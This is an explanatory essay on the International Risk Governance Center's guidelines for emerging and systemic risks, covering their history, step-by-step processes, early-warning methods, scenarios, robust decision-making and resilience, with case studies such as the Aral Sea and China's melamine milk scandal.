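# The International Risk Governance Center's guidelines on emerging and systemic risks

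## What the two guidelines are and which risks they are for

The International Risk Governance Council, later also a Center (both go by IRGC), was a Swiss think tank that worked from 2003 to 2023 on how governments and companies should handle risk. Two of its publications are step-by-step guides for organisations facing risks they do not yet understand. *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) has five steps and covers new risks, as well as known risks in unfamiliar conditions. *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) has seven steps and covers failures that can spread through a whole system, such as a fishery or a transport network. "Governance" in the titles is broader than management and includes who collects information about a risk, who passes it on, who decides, and under what rules.

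### The organisation and its two texts

The Swiss government set up IRGC in Geneva in 2003 as an independent foundation. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, trace the idea to informal talks among business leaders, officials and academics who thought that many risks needed more than management or control. This is an insiders' history, since Marie-Valentine Florin ran the secretariat and Granger Morgan chaired the scientific council. In 2012, after a government review had proposed an academic host, the secretariat moved to EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. EPFL later set up an International Risk Governance Center to run the work, in 2015 according to IRGC's home page and 2016 according to its timeline. The foundation continued alongside the Center, which is why the 2015 guidelines carry the Council's name and the 2018 guidelines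 carry the Center's.

Neither body still exists. According to EPFL, the center's activities ended on 31 July 2023. IRGC's website now lists the foundation as closed, and its assets went to the Laboratory for Energy Systems Analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institut, a Swiss federal research institute. According to the timeline, the center closed because its managing director retired. Morgan and colleagues also cite money, writing that a body that was half university center and half international think tank had trouble finding further funders, and that merger talks with other Swiss institutions failed. The laboratory keeps the publications publicly available, and a newer international network called ASRA is drawing on them to build a framework for systemic risk.

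Chabane Mazri, on leave from the French industrial-risk institute Ineris, researched the 2015 text and was its principal author. EPFL's catalogue credits it to Mazri and Florin. IRGC presented a first draft at a roundtable on 6 June 2014 and published a summary that August, *Emerging risk governance* (2014), which included an early version of the final list of possible responses. The catalogue credits the 2018 text to Florin and Nursimulu, but the acknowledgements name a third writer, Benjamin Trump. Experts met in March 2017 to discuss the concepts and again in October to review a draft. In total, more than 40 people from academia, policy and industry took part.

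Both guidelines are advice, without the force of a regulation or a technical standard. In both prefaces, IRGC says that it does not intend to build a theory and offers a process for each organisation to adapt. According to the acknowledgements in both, the views expressed do not represent a consensus of the experts consulted. It is hard to establish how many organisations have followed the steps. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they found it difficult to measure IRGC's influence beyond anecdote.

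### Familiar, emerging and systemic risks

A familiar risk is a known risk in known conditions, for which stable and tested management routines exist. IRGC's examples include salmonella infection. The 2018 text calls these risks "conventional". An emerging risk is a new risk, or a familiar one in new or unfamiliar conditions. Malaria is an ancient disease, but it counts as an emerging risk where warmer temperatures let it spread to higher altitudes than before.

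A systemic risk is the threat that a single failure or disruption spreads through a connected system and damages the whole. The financial crisis of 2008 is the plainest case. Credit losses in American housing passed from one institution to the next until they endangered markets worldwide, and the British Academy, explaining to the Queen why nobody had seen it coming, wrote that people had judged the individual risks small, perhaps rightly, while the risk to the system was vast. (IRGC uses the crisis as an illustration only. Purely financial risks are outside the scope of the 2018 guidelines, which are for technical and ecological systems and the societies bound up with them.)

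Within the emerging class, IRGC distinguishes three types by where the ignorance comes from:

- **Unknown effects.** A new product or technology arrives before anyone has much knowledge or experience of its consequences. The 2015 examples are nanotechnology and synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms.
- **Growing interdependence.** Familiar risks become connected in ways that nobody has mapped, or a system loses its safety margins. Energy, transport and communications networks are the usual places to look.
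- **Changed context.** An established technology stays the same while its surroundings change: infrastructure ages, regulations shift, or staff grow complacent after years without an accident.

IRGC notes in a footnote that it did not design the typology to anticipate risks of low probability and high consequence, or the extreme case of "unknown unknowns", though the typology does not exclude them. An organisation that goes through the three types and finds nothing has therefore not shown that it is safe from an unprecedented catastrophe. The scenario step, later in the process, does include surprises and extreme events. Ortwin Renn, who led both IRGC projects with Florin, sorted emerging risks differently in *Emerging Risks* (Renn, 2014), which dates from the same year as the first draft. His six patterns include risks that amplify others and psychosomatic risks, which have no obvious place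 among IRGC's three types.

Whether a risk is emerging also depends on what the people facing it know. Flage and Aven (2015), in *Emerging risk*, propose that people face an emerging risk in some activity when their background knowledge is weak but gives them reason to believe that a new type of event, possibly a severe one, could occur. In an earlier version, which IRGC cites, they conclude that the concept is relative. Malaria, for example, may be familiar to a lowland clinic that has treated it for generations but emerging for a health service up the mountain that has no routine for it. IRGC accepts the point and describes a continuum along which emerging risks become familiar as managers learn about them. Obesity moved along this continuum in IRGC's own work. The 2015 project used the rise of obesity to show how to write scenarios for emerging risks, and three years later IRGC listed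 it in the table of conventional risks.

The boundary between emerging and systemic risk isn't firm either. "Growing interdependence" in the 2015 list is systemic risk under another name, and in 2018 IRGC acknowledged that the earlier guidelines had treated systemic risks as one type of emerging risk. Yet the 2018 examples include climate change and the depletion of fish stocks, which were already well known. It seems better to assess novelty and spread separately, by asking whether the organisation has a tested routine for the risk in present conditions and whether one failure or one slow pressure could bring down the system around it. If the organisation has no such routine and the system could fail, the risk calls for both sets of guidelines.

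### How a connected system changes state

The 2018 text is based on the idea of a complex adaptive system, whose parts change in response to each other and to their surroundings, so that nobody can predict the whole from the parts. Such systems have both negative feedback, which dampens a change and keeps the system as it is, and positive feedback, which amplifies the change.

IRGC explains the result with a picture from Scheffer's 2009 book *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society*. A ball rests in one of two cups separated by a ridge. The ball represents the system's present condition, and each cup represents a regime, a stable state in which the system tends to stay. After a small push, the ball rolls back, which illustrates negative feedback. A harder push sends it over the ridge into the other cup, whose slopes then hold it there. This move is a regime shift, and the threshold the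 ball crosses is a tipping point. Slow changes in underlying conditions may also flatten the ball's cup until a very small push is enough to cause a shift.

The Aral Sea, once one of the four largest lakes in the world, declined slowly. From the 1960s, irrigation projects for cotton and wheat diverted the two rivers that fed it. By 2007 the lake had shrunk to 10% of its original size, and by 2014 its eastern basin was dry. The bed became a salt desert full of pesticide residues, and poisonous dust storms blew from it across the region. In 2018, IRGC concluded that the lake's ecosystem had crossed a threshold and that the shift was irreversible.

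People carry on toward such a threshold partly because they learn by trial and error. Before the tipping point, the results of an error can look good, so they repeat it. After the tipping point, they recognize the error too late or only after too much harm. Each person is also responsible for only part of the system, and nobody has the authority to act on the whole. And each user gains in the short run by leaving restraint to the others.

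The Aral Sea fits IRGC's main definition of systemic risk poorly, since no single failure set off the collapse. It is closer to another definition that IRGC quotes, from a 2009 work by Hendricks on finance, which describes systemic risk as the risk of a move to a much worse equilibrium that self-reinforcing feedback makes hard to reverse. The difference matters in practice because an organisation that looks only for an accident that might spread will miss slow pressure that is making its own system less stable.

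### Where probabilities stop being usable

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, which works only if the causes are reasonably stable. IRGC shows when this method stops working by using a scale from Walker, Marchau and Swanson (2010), which has four levels of uncertainty between complete determinism and total ignorance.

1. The future is clear enough. One model of the system gives one estimate, with a margin of error.
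2. There are several possible futures, and the analyst can attach a probability to each.
3. There are many plausible futures and several rival models of how the system works. The range of outcomes is known, their probabilities are not.
4. The future is unknown, and people know only that they do not know.

Probabilities are no longer reliable at Levels 3 and 4, which together make up "deep uncertainty". A hypothetical port planning a sea wall is at Level 2 if it can estimate the odds of each flood height from long tide records, and at Level 3 if experts' models of the coast disagree and nobody can tell which is right.

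Even at Level 2, a forecast can mislead. IRGC imagines five junctions in a row, where the most likely branch at each has a probability of 0.8. The chance that events follow the most likely branch every time is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, so the "most probable" future has about a 0.672 chance of not happening. This is a good argument against planning for one forecast, but not against using probabilities, since an analyst who trusts the five figures can also calculate how likely events are to leave the main path.

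A more serious limit is that assessors choose which events to consider. Assessors of nuclear power plants routinely include aeroplane crashes, but assessors of other infrastructure generally leave them out, even though an aeroplane could hit that too. IRGC therefore uses scenarios for deep uncertainty, since they need no probabilities. But it admits that an organisation still needs some assumption about which threats are likely in order to shorten a long list of possible ones.

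### Five steps and seven steps

The two processes have the same basic structure, and each has a coordinator, called the "conductor" in the 2015 guidelines and the "navigator" in the 2018 guidelines. The steps below are matched by task.

| Task | Emerging risks (2015) | Systemic risks (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Study the surroundings | 1. Make sense of the present and explore the future | 1. Explore the system, define its boundaries and dynamics |
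| Imagine what may happen | 2. Develop scenarios based on narratives and models | 2. Develop scenarios |
| Set goals | No separate step | 3. Determine goals and the level of tolerability for risk and uncertainty |
| Find a response | 3. Generate risk management options and formulate strategy | 4. Co-develop management strategies |
| Deal with surprises | No separate step | 5. Address unanticipated barriers and sudden critical shifts |
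| Act | 4. Implement strategy | 6. Decide, test and implement strategies |
| Review | 5. Review risk development and decisions | 7. Monitor, learn from strategy implementation, review and adapt |

The first steps of the two guidelines look alike but differ in what the organisation studies. For an emerging risk, it scans for early hints and imagines where they might lead. For a systemic risk, IRGC wants it first to gather facts about the system, model it, and decide where it ends. IRGC warns that any such boundary is an artificial device to make analysis possible, and that the choice of boundary affects which systemic risks the organisation will see. For instance, a water ministry that drew the boundary around the cotton fields would have left out the Aral Sea.

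The 2018 guidelines make setting goals a separate step. The board sets goals for the short, medium and long term, considering how much risk the organisation is willing to take (its risk appetite). In the 2015 guidelines, risk appetite was one of several considerations in choosing a strategy. The separate step makes sense where the system itself may be about to change, because the organisation then has to decide whether to preserve the present regime or help bring about another.

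Another addition is that IRGC asks an organisation to "co-develop" strategies with the other actors, because nobody controls the whole system and the organisation cannot protect it alone. One of IRGC's models is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments, with input from industry, agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

In Step 5, the organisation normally prepares for obstacles that its plans have missed. The coordinator may also start at this step in an emergency, when a regime shift is imminent or under way and there is no time for exploration and scenarios. IRGC is inconsistent about which steps the organisation then skips for the time being: Steps 1 to 3 in one passage, Steps 1 to 4 in another. Step 4 is where the organisation works out a strategy with others, so an organisation that adopts the guidelines would do well to decide in advance whether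 to skip it in an emergency.

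## Finding a risk early: causes, warning signs and scenarios

An organisation that is not yet in an emergency begins by studying its surroundings. IRGC suggests that the organisation check for conditions in which risks tend to grow, collect and sort early signs of change, and then write scenarios. Where good data exist, it can also look for statistical signs that a system is losing stability.

### Twelve contributing factors

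The list of conditions comes from IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* (2010), which compares a new risk to a seed and the contributing factors to the soil it grows in.

1. **Scientific unknowns:** gaps in knowledge lead people to overlook or misjudge a risk.
2. **Loss of safety margins:** a system has too little slack to absorb a disruption.
3. **Positive feedback:** a change amplifies itself.
4. **Varying susceptibilities:** the same hazard harms some groups more than others.
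5. **Conflicts about interests, values and science:** disputes hold up assessment or early action.
6. **Social dynamics:** people's ways of living change.
7. **Technological advances:** a technology arrives ahead of the research, monitoring or regulation it needs.
8. **Temporal complications:** the harm appears late, or beyond the period for which managers plan.
9. **Communication:** information is late, incomplete, misleading or absent.
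10. **Information asymmetries:** some people hold key information that others lack.
11. **Perverse incentives:** rules or rewards encourage risky behaviour or discourage prevention.
12. **Malicious motives and acts:** someone intends the harm.

A system loses its safety margin when the stress on it exceeds what it can cope with. In *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*, Belinda Cleeland of IRGC explains how this happens. As connections become closer and faster, each component comes to affect others almost at once. Two unrelated failures can then combine in a way nobody foresaw, or one failure can bring down one component after another. Kroeger (2010) gives the Western European blackout of 4 November 2006 as an example of a system that crossed a threshold and changed state abruptly. Firewalls and spare capacity limit such cascades, but they cost money and help only in an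 emergency, so shareholders and taxpayers press managers to cut them.

Positive feedback drives a stock-market panic. A few nervous investors sell, others get scared and sell too, and the falling prices scare still more. Cleeland advises managers to look for feedback as well as dense connections, because strong feedback also occurs in fairly simple systems. One sign of feedback is an effect far out of proportion to its cause.

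IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) examines China's tainted-milk scandal of 2008, to which perverse incentives and information asymmetries both contributed. After 13 babies died in 2004 from formula made of starch and sugar, China imposed strict nutrition requirements. Protein was expensive, and the test for it measured nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is 67% nitrogen by mass, so producers could dilute milk, add melamine and pass the test. The requirements were meant to protect infants, but they had made it profitable to add a poison to milk. At least six infants died, and an estimated 294,000 people fell ill.

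The manufacturer Sanlu confirmed on 2 August 2008 that its formula was contaminated. But the Chinese government had ordered the suppression of bad news during the Beijing Olympics, and the problem became public only on 9 September, when New Zealand's government disclosed it. The New Zealand company Fonterra, which owned 43% of Sanlu, had alerted the country's ambassador. IRGC acknowledges that secrecy does not always make a risk worse. A bank, for instance, is safer if burglars do not know how its alarms work.

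The twelve factors reflect the collective judgement of experts, and Cleeland says that they are not necessarily exhaustive and cannot replace detailed knowledge of the risk in question. Almost any large organisation will also recognise most of the twelve in its surroundings, which limits the list's use for detecting risks. IRGC illustrates causation with the INUS model, in which different combinations of conditions can each produce the same outcome and no single condition is enough. Counting the factors would therefore not help much, because three in the wrong combination may be more dangerous than eight that do not interact.

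The list works better as a set of prompts. For each factor, IRGC asks whether it amplifies or dampens the risk, whether anyone can control it, and whether it is technical or social. If a food regulator had asked who would gain by cheating on its protein test, it might have found the perverse incentive before anyone fell ill.

### Weak signals and the filter

A weak signal is early, poor and ambiguous information that may point to a coming change. In 2007, pet food exported from China to the United States caused fatal kidney failure in at least 1,000 cats and dogs. Investigators found melamine in the food and traced it to Chinese wheat flour that had been adulterated to make its protein content look higher. IRGC counts this among the warnings that came well before the milk scandal.

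Horizon scanning is the systematic search for such signals. IRGC suggests expert panels, automated searches of scientific papers and social media, and regular checks for the twelve factors. An organisation without the staff for this can begin with lists from foresight agencies or consultancies.

Practitioners disagree about how widely to search. In the appendix to its 2015 guidelines, IRGC describes how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) stopped screening all sources of information after an external review in 2012 and now starts from experts' recommendations. The Dutch public health institute RIVM runs a more open search for new risks from chemicals. Experts' recommendations bring in less noise but are more likely to reflect what the experts are already watching.

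Even a narrow search can produce more signals than an organisation has time to study. IRGC offers six criteria for choosing among them: the organisation's exposure, its vulnerability, the possible impact on its business or core values, the likelihood of the threat, the time before it becomes real, and how aware competitors and civil society are of it. The coordinator adapts the criteria to the organisation. IRGC warns that filtering "is not a neutral process", because the choice of filter can greatly influence which risks the organisation examines.

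Suppose a food regulator had applied these criteria to the pet deaths in 2007. The threat would have scored low on likelihood, because the few existing laboratory analyses had found that melamine had low toxicity in animals. It would have scored high on vulnerability, because many infants live almost entirely on formula and would accumulate any contaminant in it. A regulator that filtered mainly on likelihood could therefore have dropped an issue that filtering on vulnerability would have kept. Likelihood is an especially poor criterion for new risks, because a low estimate may reflect only a lack of research.

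The awareness criterion is ambiguous because IRGC does not say whether wide awareness should move a threat up the list, since others have noticed something, or down it, since others may be dealing with it. Melamine use in animal feed was an open secret in the Chinese industry, but this did not protect anyone.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, has run a system of this kind for years. It is called SONAR, for "Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk". As IRGC describes it, employees and outside experts contribute "notions", or hints of a possible hazard, through a shared platform, and Swiss Re gathers more from the media, think tanks and scientific organisations. Each notion then goes through two filters:

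- **Importance:** how new it is, how good the evidence is, what experts think and the public knows, where it applies and how soon it could have an effect.
- **Relevance to insurance:** which areas of business it affects, how far losses could accumulate and whether anyone can control the risk.

The emerging-risk unit writes short narratives of how each remaining notion could become a loss or a business opportunity. A business manager then takes over and may develop a new product or exclude the risk from existing policies. The eight emerging risks in Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025) include extreme heat, fungi that resist fungicides, and possible claims over ultra-processed food. Swiss Re selected them as "deserving of insurer attention". That test is reasonable for an insurer, but even a very dangerous hazard could fail it if it mainly harmed uninsured people.

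The order of the steps can also cause an organisation to miss a risk. In SONAR, nobody writes a narrative for a notion that fails a filter, although writing one might have revealed how a small loss could grow. IRGC has the organisation filter the remaining threats again after the scenario step, but this doesn't restore any that were rejected in the first round. IRGC does ask for a list of rejected threats and for regular updates when new information arrives. An organisation could also pick a few rejected signals at random each year and write scenarios for them, which would take little extra work.

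### Scenarios and event trees

IRGC uses "scenario" to mean a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points at which a decision could change the outcome. Predictive scenarios assume that a system will keep following the same rules. Normative scenarios start from a desirable future and work backwards. IRGC relies mainly on explorative scenarios, which start from a "what if?" question. In 2007, the food regulator might have asked what would happen if milk producers did what the flour producers had done. That question leads quickly to infants, who depend on a single product, and to a protein test whose results melamine can inflate. It also suggests a way to intervene, which is to test milk for melamine directly.

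IRGC recommends a small set of clearly different scenarios, including a reference case and a worst case, each with its assumptions written out. It also recommends an external facilitator, because people tend to overestimate the probability of futures that seem plausible to them. Developing scenarios is slow and expensive, and some are out of date before they are published. An organisation can adapt existing scenarios instead, but its managers may not engage with scenarios they didn't help write.

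For systemic risks, IRGC compares the exercise to stress tests of how large banks would respond to various financial shocks. The aim is to find where the system fails and how the failure would spread, without estimating how likely each shock is.

IRGC argues for scenarios partly by presenting the five junctions described earlier, where the likeliest path has a 0.328 chance, as a limitation of probabilistic risk assessment in general. But instead of relying on a single path, risk analysts usually draw an event tree with all the branches and add up the probabilities of every path that ends in harm.

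For example, if each of the five junctions has just two branches, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 whatever happened earlier, the tree has 32 paths. If harm follows whenever events take the less likely branch at least twice, 26 of those paths end in harm. Even the most likely of the 26 has a probability of only 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.02, so someone who looked at them one by one might dismiss them all. Together they have a probability of about 0.26.

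An event tree is therefore the better tool when it is complete and its probabilities are sound. Under deep uncertainty, neither condition holds. A tree of the ways milk could become unsafe, drawn before 2007, might well have had no branch for a chemical used in plastics, and no calculation can make up for a missing branch. Scenarios help people think of such branches. If some probabilities turn out to be usable, the organisation should use them.

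### Statistical early-warning signals

Analysts have to interpret weak signals, but the 2018 guidelines also discuss signals they can calculate. The best known is critical slowing down. A system near a tipping point often recovers from small shocks more slowly than a stable one. Each measurement of the system then resembles the previous one more closely, and the measurements vary more widely overall.

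A simple autoregressive model, a standard tool in statistics, shows why the two changes go together. Let *x* be the system's distance from its normal state. At each step, a fraction *a* of that distance remains and a random shock is added:

next *x* = *a* × *x* + shock

Here *a* is also the correlation between successive values. If the shocks are independent and have variance *s*², the variance *V* of *x* settles where *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²). When *a* is 0.5, 12.5% of a disturbance remains after three steps, and the variance is 1.33*s*². When *a* is 0.9, 73% remains after three steps, and the variance is 5.26*s*², almost four times as large. As *a* approaches 1, the system hardly recovers and the variance grows without limit.

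The same formula shows how a false alarm can arise. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original *s*². An analyst who looked only at variance could not tell a lake that was losing stability from a healthy lake in a run of stormy years. The correlation between successive values would distinguish them, because it stays at 0.5 in the healthy lake. This is one reason to follow several indicators together, as IRGC recommends. Other indicators include flickering, when a system jumps back and forth between two states, and changes in spatial pattern, such as vegetation breaking up into patches.

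IRGC acknowledges that warning signals are harder to read in real systems than in the model. The signals often come too late. By the time differences between parts of a lake increase, for example, excess nutrients have usually already begun to overwhelm it. Systems may also slow down before a change that is not catastrophic, and some shifts produce no slowing down that analysts can detect. In cases of desertification, this indicator missed known regime shifts, and the extent of grass cover was a better guide. A false alarm may lead to an intervention that itself sets off a regime shift, while a missed signal leaves managers with an illusion of control.

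IRGC is inconsistent about how early the signals appear. In Step 1 it says that they appear only once a shift has begun, but its background chapter reports that one type, a growth in slow fluctuations relative to fast ones, can give enough warning to prevent a shift. The studies it cites on reliability date from 2009 to 2016. On that evidence, a signal is a good reason to examine a system more closely but cannot show when a shift will come. The method also needs a long series of regular measurements, which a well-monitored fishery may have. A new technology will not have one, so an organisation assessing it has to depend on weak signals and scenarios.

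### Warnings that do not lead to action

People often find missed signals and dismissed alerts after a catastrophe, according to a passage from the US National Academy of Engineering that opens Barrager and North (2010), in *Assessing and Managing Emerging Risks*. Hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were, since few people go back to count the signals that no catastrophe followed. But people can ignore strong signals too. Sanlu, for example, confirmed that its formula was poisonous more than a month before the public knew.

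One reason organisations fail to act is that successful prevention is hard to see. IRGC reports that Swiss Re has found it extremely difficult to show that the process works by estimating avoided losses. Managers also find it hard to justify spending on an uncertain threat when the money is needed for known risks. Public bodies have another reason to hesitate because, as EFSA has learned, calling something a risk can attract heavy media attention.

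IRGC uses Cape Town's water shortage as its example of inaction. In 2018, during the crisis, it wrote that the city had taken few formal steps despite years of warnings, and that residents had not substantially reduced their water use. The mayor's office complained that most people did not seem to care about "Day Zero", when the city would run out of water. Day Zero never came, because residents and businesses cut their use under strict limits and the winter rains of 2018 raised reservoir levels. The example still illustrates the years of delay before the crisis, but it no longer shows that people will ignore a warning to the end.

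Late action could work there because people can cut their water use within weeks. Many systems respond much more slowly. According to IRGC, a decision to reduce harvests can prevent a regime shift in a fishery in less than a decade if the cause is overfishing, but a decision to restore the shoreline takes about four decades to work if the cause is shoreline development. A warning 20 years ahead would give ample time to deal with overfishing but would come 20 years too late for shoreline development, even before allowing for the time people take to agree on what to do.

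An organisation that filters threats by lead time should therefore compare each threat's lead time with how long a response would take. IRGC makes a similar point about a chart from Cranfield University in England, which places threats by when their impact may arrive. Some threats ten or more years away may still need an immediate decision.

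## Choosing a response and revising it

Organisations often have to choose a response before they know how a threat will develop. IRGC therefore advises them to prepare a response to each scenario in advance and to set two thresholds: the level of harm they can accept without acting, and the point after which action comes too late. The chance to intervene is often brief, and an organisation may miss it if it only starts designing its response then.

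### Six options for an emerging risk

The 2015 guidelines list six kinds of response, which an organisation can combine.

1. **Act on the contributing factors.** This fits when the organisation, alone or with others, can control some of the conditions that help the risk to grow. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, does this by making companies show that they can use a substance safely or else replace it.
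2. **Take precautions.** This fits when the harm could be unacceptable or irreversible. The organisation avoids the activity, or allows it only in a limited and reversible form while it learns more. An insurer, for example, may refuse to cover cyberattacks until it can measure the risk.
3. **Reduce vulnerability.** This fits when the organisation cannot stop the events that lead to harm, or when stopping them would cost too much. It can add backup equipment, train staff or prepare to recover quickly.
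4. **Change the risk appetite.** The organisation leaves the hazard as it is, accepts more risk and sets money aside for losses. This fits when the possible gains are high and the organisation could survive the loss.
5. **Use conventional tools.** This fits when a familiar risk appears in new conditions. Where malaria reaches higher altitudes, health services can use the methods of prevention and treatment that already work in the lowlands.
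6. **Do nothing.** This fits when the scenarios suggest that a threat is implausible or minor. The organisation keeps watching it and explains its reasons, because others may mistake a deliberate choice for ignorance.

REACH acts on two contributing factors. Each substance can have only one registration, so companies that want to use it have to share what they know. Sharing narrows the gap between those who hold information and those who need it, and can reveal what nobody has studied. IRGC explains the design but gives no figures on whether the law has made chemicals safer.

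The choice of response depends mainly on how much the organisation knows about the risk. If it knows little and the harm could be severe, IRGC recommends precautions and resilience. If it knows the risk well and only the conditions are new, it can use conventional tools or accept more risk. Precautions that rely on limited, reversible exposure cannot continue indefinitely, so the organisation also has to identify when it will need to act more decisively.

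Accepting more risk may be unfair, because the people who accept a risk may not be the ones it harms. Patients with a deadly virus such as Ebola may reasonably accept a riskier drug than patients who already have a treatment. IRGC suggests that health services share the risk with manufacturers, for instance through a refund if the drug does not work. But a refund covers only the financial loss, not any injury to the patient.

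### Three strategies for a systemic risk

Most of the six options are meant for an organisation that is mainly protecting itself. IRGC's 2018 guidelines also propose three strategies for the system around the organisation. Organisations can combine these strategies or use them one after another as a regime shift comes closer.

The first option is to support the system's own ability to organise and repair itself. Suppose a city gives drivers live traffic information so that they can find their own way around a blocked road. The city does not have to direct each car, but the drivers may all divert through the same village. IRGC acknowledges that some systems cannot organise themselves safely, and that those that can may settle into a state their managers do not want.

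Another strategy is to intervene, which IRGC divides into four approaches:

- **Prevention** makes a regime shift less likely, for example by building flood defences. It can backfire if higher dykes make people feel safe enough to build behind them, since a dyke failure then causes greater losses.
- **Mitigation** reduces a known cause of harm, for example through public regulation.
- **Adaptation** keeps society and ecosystems working under the new regime. Farmers might change their practices as the climate changes. It fits when prevention is impossible or too expensive, or when the two regimes are not very different.
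- **Transformation** moves the system deliberately into a better regime. IRGC's example is Germany's energy transition. Such changes usually begin on a small scale, while the larger system stays stable.

The remaining strategy is to plan for emergency response and recovery in a crisis, without necessarily changing the system beforehand. IRGC writes, without citing evidence, that the plans made for critical infrastructure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were "fully effective" when Harvey and Irma struck in 2017.

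IRGC considers mitigation "rarely suitable" for complex systemic risks, though it wants mitigation in every portfolio. Mitigation works best when a cause has a clear effect and interacts little with other risks. In a tightly connected system, several causes may act together, and an intervention against one of them can have unexpected effects elsewhere. After a regime shift, removing the original cause may not restore the old regime.

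However, the judgement is too sweeping. The Montreal Protocol, one of IRGC's models, worked by removing an identified cause. IRGC also lists climate change as a systemic risk and accepts that regulation can address some of its direct causes. The better conclusion is that mitigation is seldom enough by itself, especially when it starts late.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

When probabilities are reliable, an organisation can choose the plan with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, IRGC recommends a robust decision, one that does well enough in many possible futures though it may be best in none. In an invented example that shows how this differs from other rules, an organisation has two plans and has identified three futures. The numbers are its gains or losses under each plan in each future.

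| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 10 | −80 |
| Plan B | 40 | 35 | 30 |

An optimist who compares the best cases chooses A, because 100 is more than 40. A pessimist who compares the worst cases chooses B, because a gain of 30 is better than a loss of 80. If the organisation needs at least 25 to meet its commitments, B is the robust choice, because it is good enough in all three futures and A is good enough in only one.

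Plausible probabilities could still favour A. If the three futures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A has an average payoff of 55 and B only 37.5. Compared with B, A gains 60 more in Future 1, 25 less in Future 2 and 110 less in Future 3. With *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ as the probabilities, A is better on average when:

60*p*₁ > 25*p*₂ + 110*p*₃

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to *p*₁ − *p*₃ > 5/17, or about 0.29. The organisation therefore doesn't need exact probabilities. If its experts disagree but all put *p*₁ at least 0.3 above *p*₃, A has the higher average on every expert's estimates. B may still be the wiser choice if a loss of 80 would bankrupt the organisation, since it would not survive to benefit from A's higher average.

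The result also depends on the organisation's threshold and which futures it has imagined. A fourth future in which B failed badly would change the answer. Under IRGC's loose working definition, a decision can count as robust if it performs well in "more than one" scenario, so with a threshold of 10, plan A would qualify despite the loss of 80.

A decision can also be robust because it leaves room to change course, which IRGC illustrates with real options, a method from finance. An investor pays for the right, but not the obligation, to commit money later. Suppose the organisation in the invented example could spend 5 on a trial that showed which future was coming. It would choose A in Future 1 and B in the other two, and its payoffs after paying for the trial would be 95, 30 and 25. All three meet the threshold of 25, and the organisation keeps most of A's best payoff. But the trial has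 to produce a clear result while both plans are still available.

IRGC recommends testing a response on a small scale where possible. Before the Affordable Care Act, for example, US states such as Massachusetts experimented with their own health-insurance exchanges, and the law drew on some of their experience. Where a mistake would be irreversible or extremely costly, IRGC advises simulation instead.

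The think tank RAND used simulation to study the Colorado River's water supply, which almost 40 million people depend on. As IRGC describes the study, researchers varied demand, climate and reservoir operations, then tested how each strategy affected water supply, electricity, water quality and flood control. They recommended the strategies that performed well across the scenarios and identified "signposts", measurable thresholds that managers could use to decide when to act.

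### Resilience and its cost

For unforeseen shocks, IRGC relies on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, recover and adapt. The US National Academy of Sciences' definition stops at adapting, while the OECD's also includes transforming the system. The difference affects what an organisation prepares for, since a company that can quickly restore its old business may still fail if customers no longer want what it sells.

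Much of a system's ability to cope with failure comes from four features. Redundancy provides a spare when something fails. Modularity lets people disconnect a failing part before the damage spreads. Diversity makes it less likely that everything will fail for the same reason, and local discretion lets people near the problem act without waiting for orders.

These features depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has two generators, each with a 10% chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If both generators are in a basement that floods, the chance could be close to 10%, and the second generator would add almost no protection. Diversity, such as a different location or power source, makes the redundancy useful.

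Building resilience makes a system less efficient, since spare capacity is expensive and separate modules can't share resources as easily. A system that is resilient to one shock may also be vulnerable to another. International food trade lets countries import what they cannot grow, but it can also spread contaminated food, whose source is hard to trace.

IRGC's main example of resilience is Walmart's response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The American retailer had a permanent continuity team of six to ten people, which could grow to 60 in a major emergency and included senior staff from every part of the company. Walmart tracked hurricanes with its own software and paid private forecasters. Two days before landfall, 50 people were working in the command centre. The company moved generators and other supplies close to the expected damage, but outside the worst of it, so that stores could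 reopen quickly.

Walmart managers in the affected area could also act without approval. One who had lost contact with his superiors drove a bulldozer through his ruined store, recovered the undamaged goods and gave residents access to them. Senior managers later praised such decisions. The company shipped 2,500 truckloads of merchandise in the three weeks after landfall, and its stores got food and water to the worst-hit areas of New Orleans much faster than the federal emergency agency did.

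IRGC presents this as evidence that an efficient company can also be resilient. Walmart kept the cost low because most of the 60 people had other jobs until the emergency, and it already used trucks and warehouses every day. An electricity company has a harder choice, since a spare transformer earns nothing until it is used. The example is also a single success that IRGC selected afterwards, so it cannot show how often companies with similar preparations fail, or which preparations led to Walmart's success.

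### Planned adaptive governance

A response that suits present knowledge may become wrong as evidence arrives. Most organisations can change a rule when it fails, but planned adaptive governance builds revision into the rule from the start. IRGC describes it as combining a commitment to review the rule, monitoring of how the rule performs, and research that informs the review. IRGC considers the full combination rare. Regulators in the United States and Europe have used the approach for air quality, for example.

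In its 2015 guidelines, IRGC says the review should check whether the assumptions behind the decision still hold and whether the response is working. If the assumptions have changed, the organisation needs new scenarios, but if only the response is failing, it can keep the scenarios and choose another option.

Revising rules regularly creates uncertainty for people who have to make long-term commitments. A company may build a factory to meet today's standard and find that the next review makes it obsolete. Frequent revision is also difficult for legislators, who cannot reopen a law every year. If reviews are scheduled in advance, investors at least know when the rule may change. It also helps if the regulator states which findings would lead it to tighten or relax the rule.

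IRGC's example in medicine is adaptive licensing, which the European Medicines Agency began to pilot in March 2014 and later renamed "adaptive pathways". Regulators usually either approve a drug or refuse it. Under the adaptive approach, they first approve it for a small group of patients who are likely to benefit most. The company then gathers more evidence under a binding plan, and regulators use that evidence to widen or narrow the approved use.

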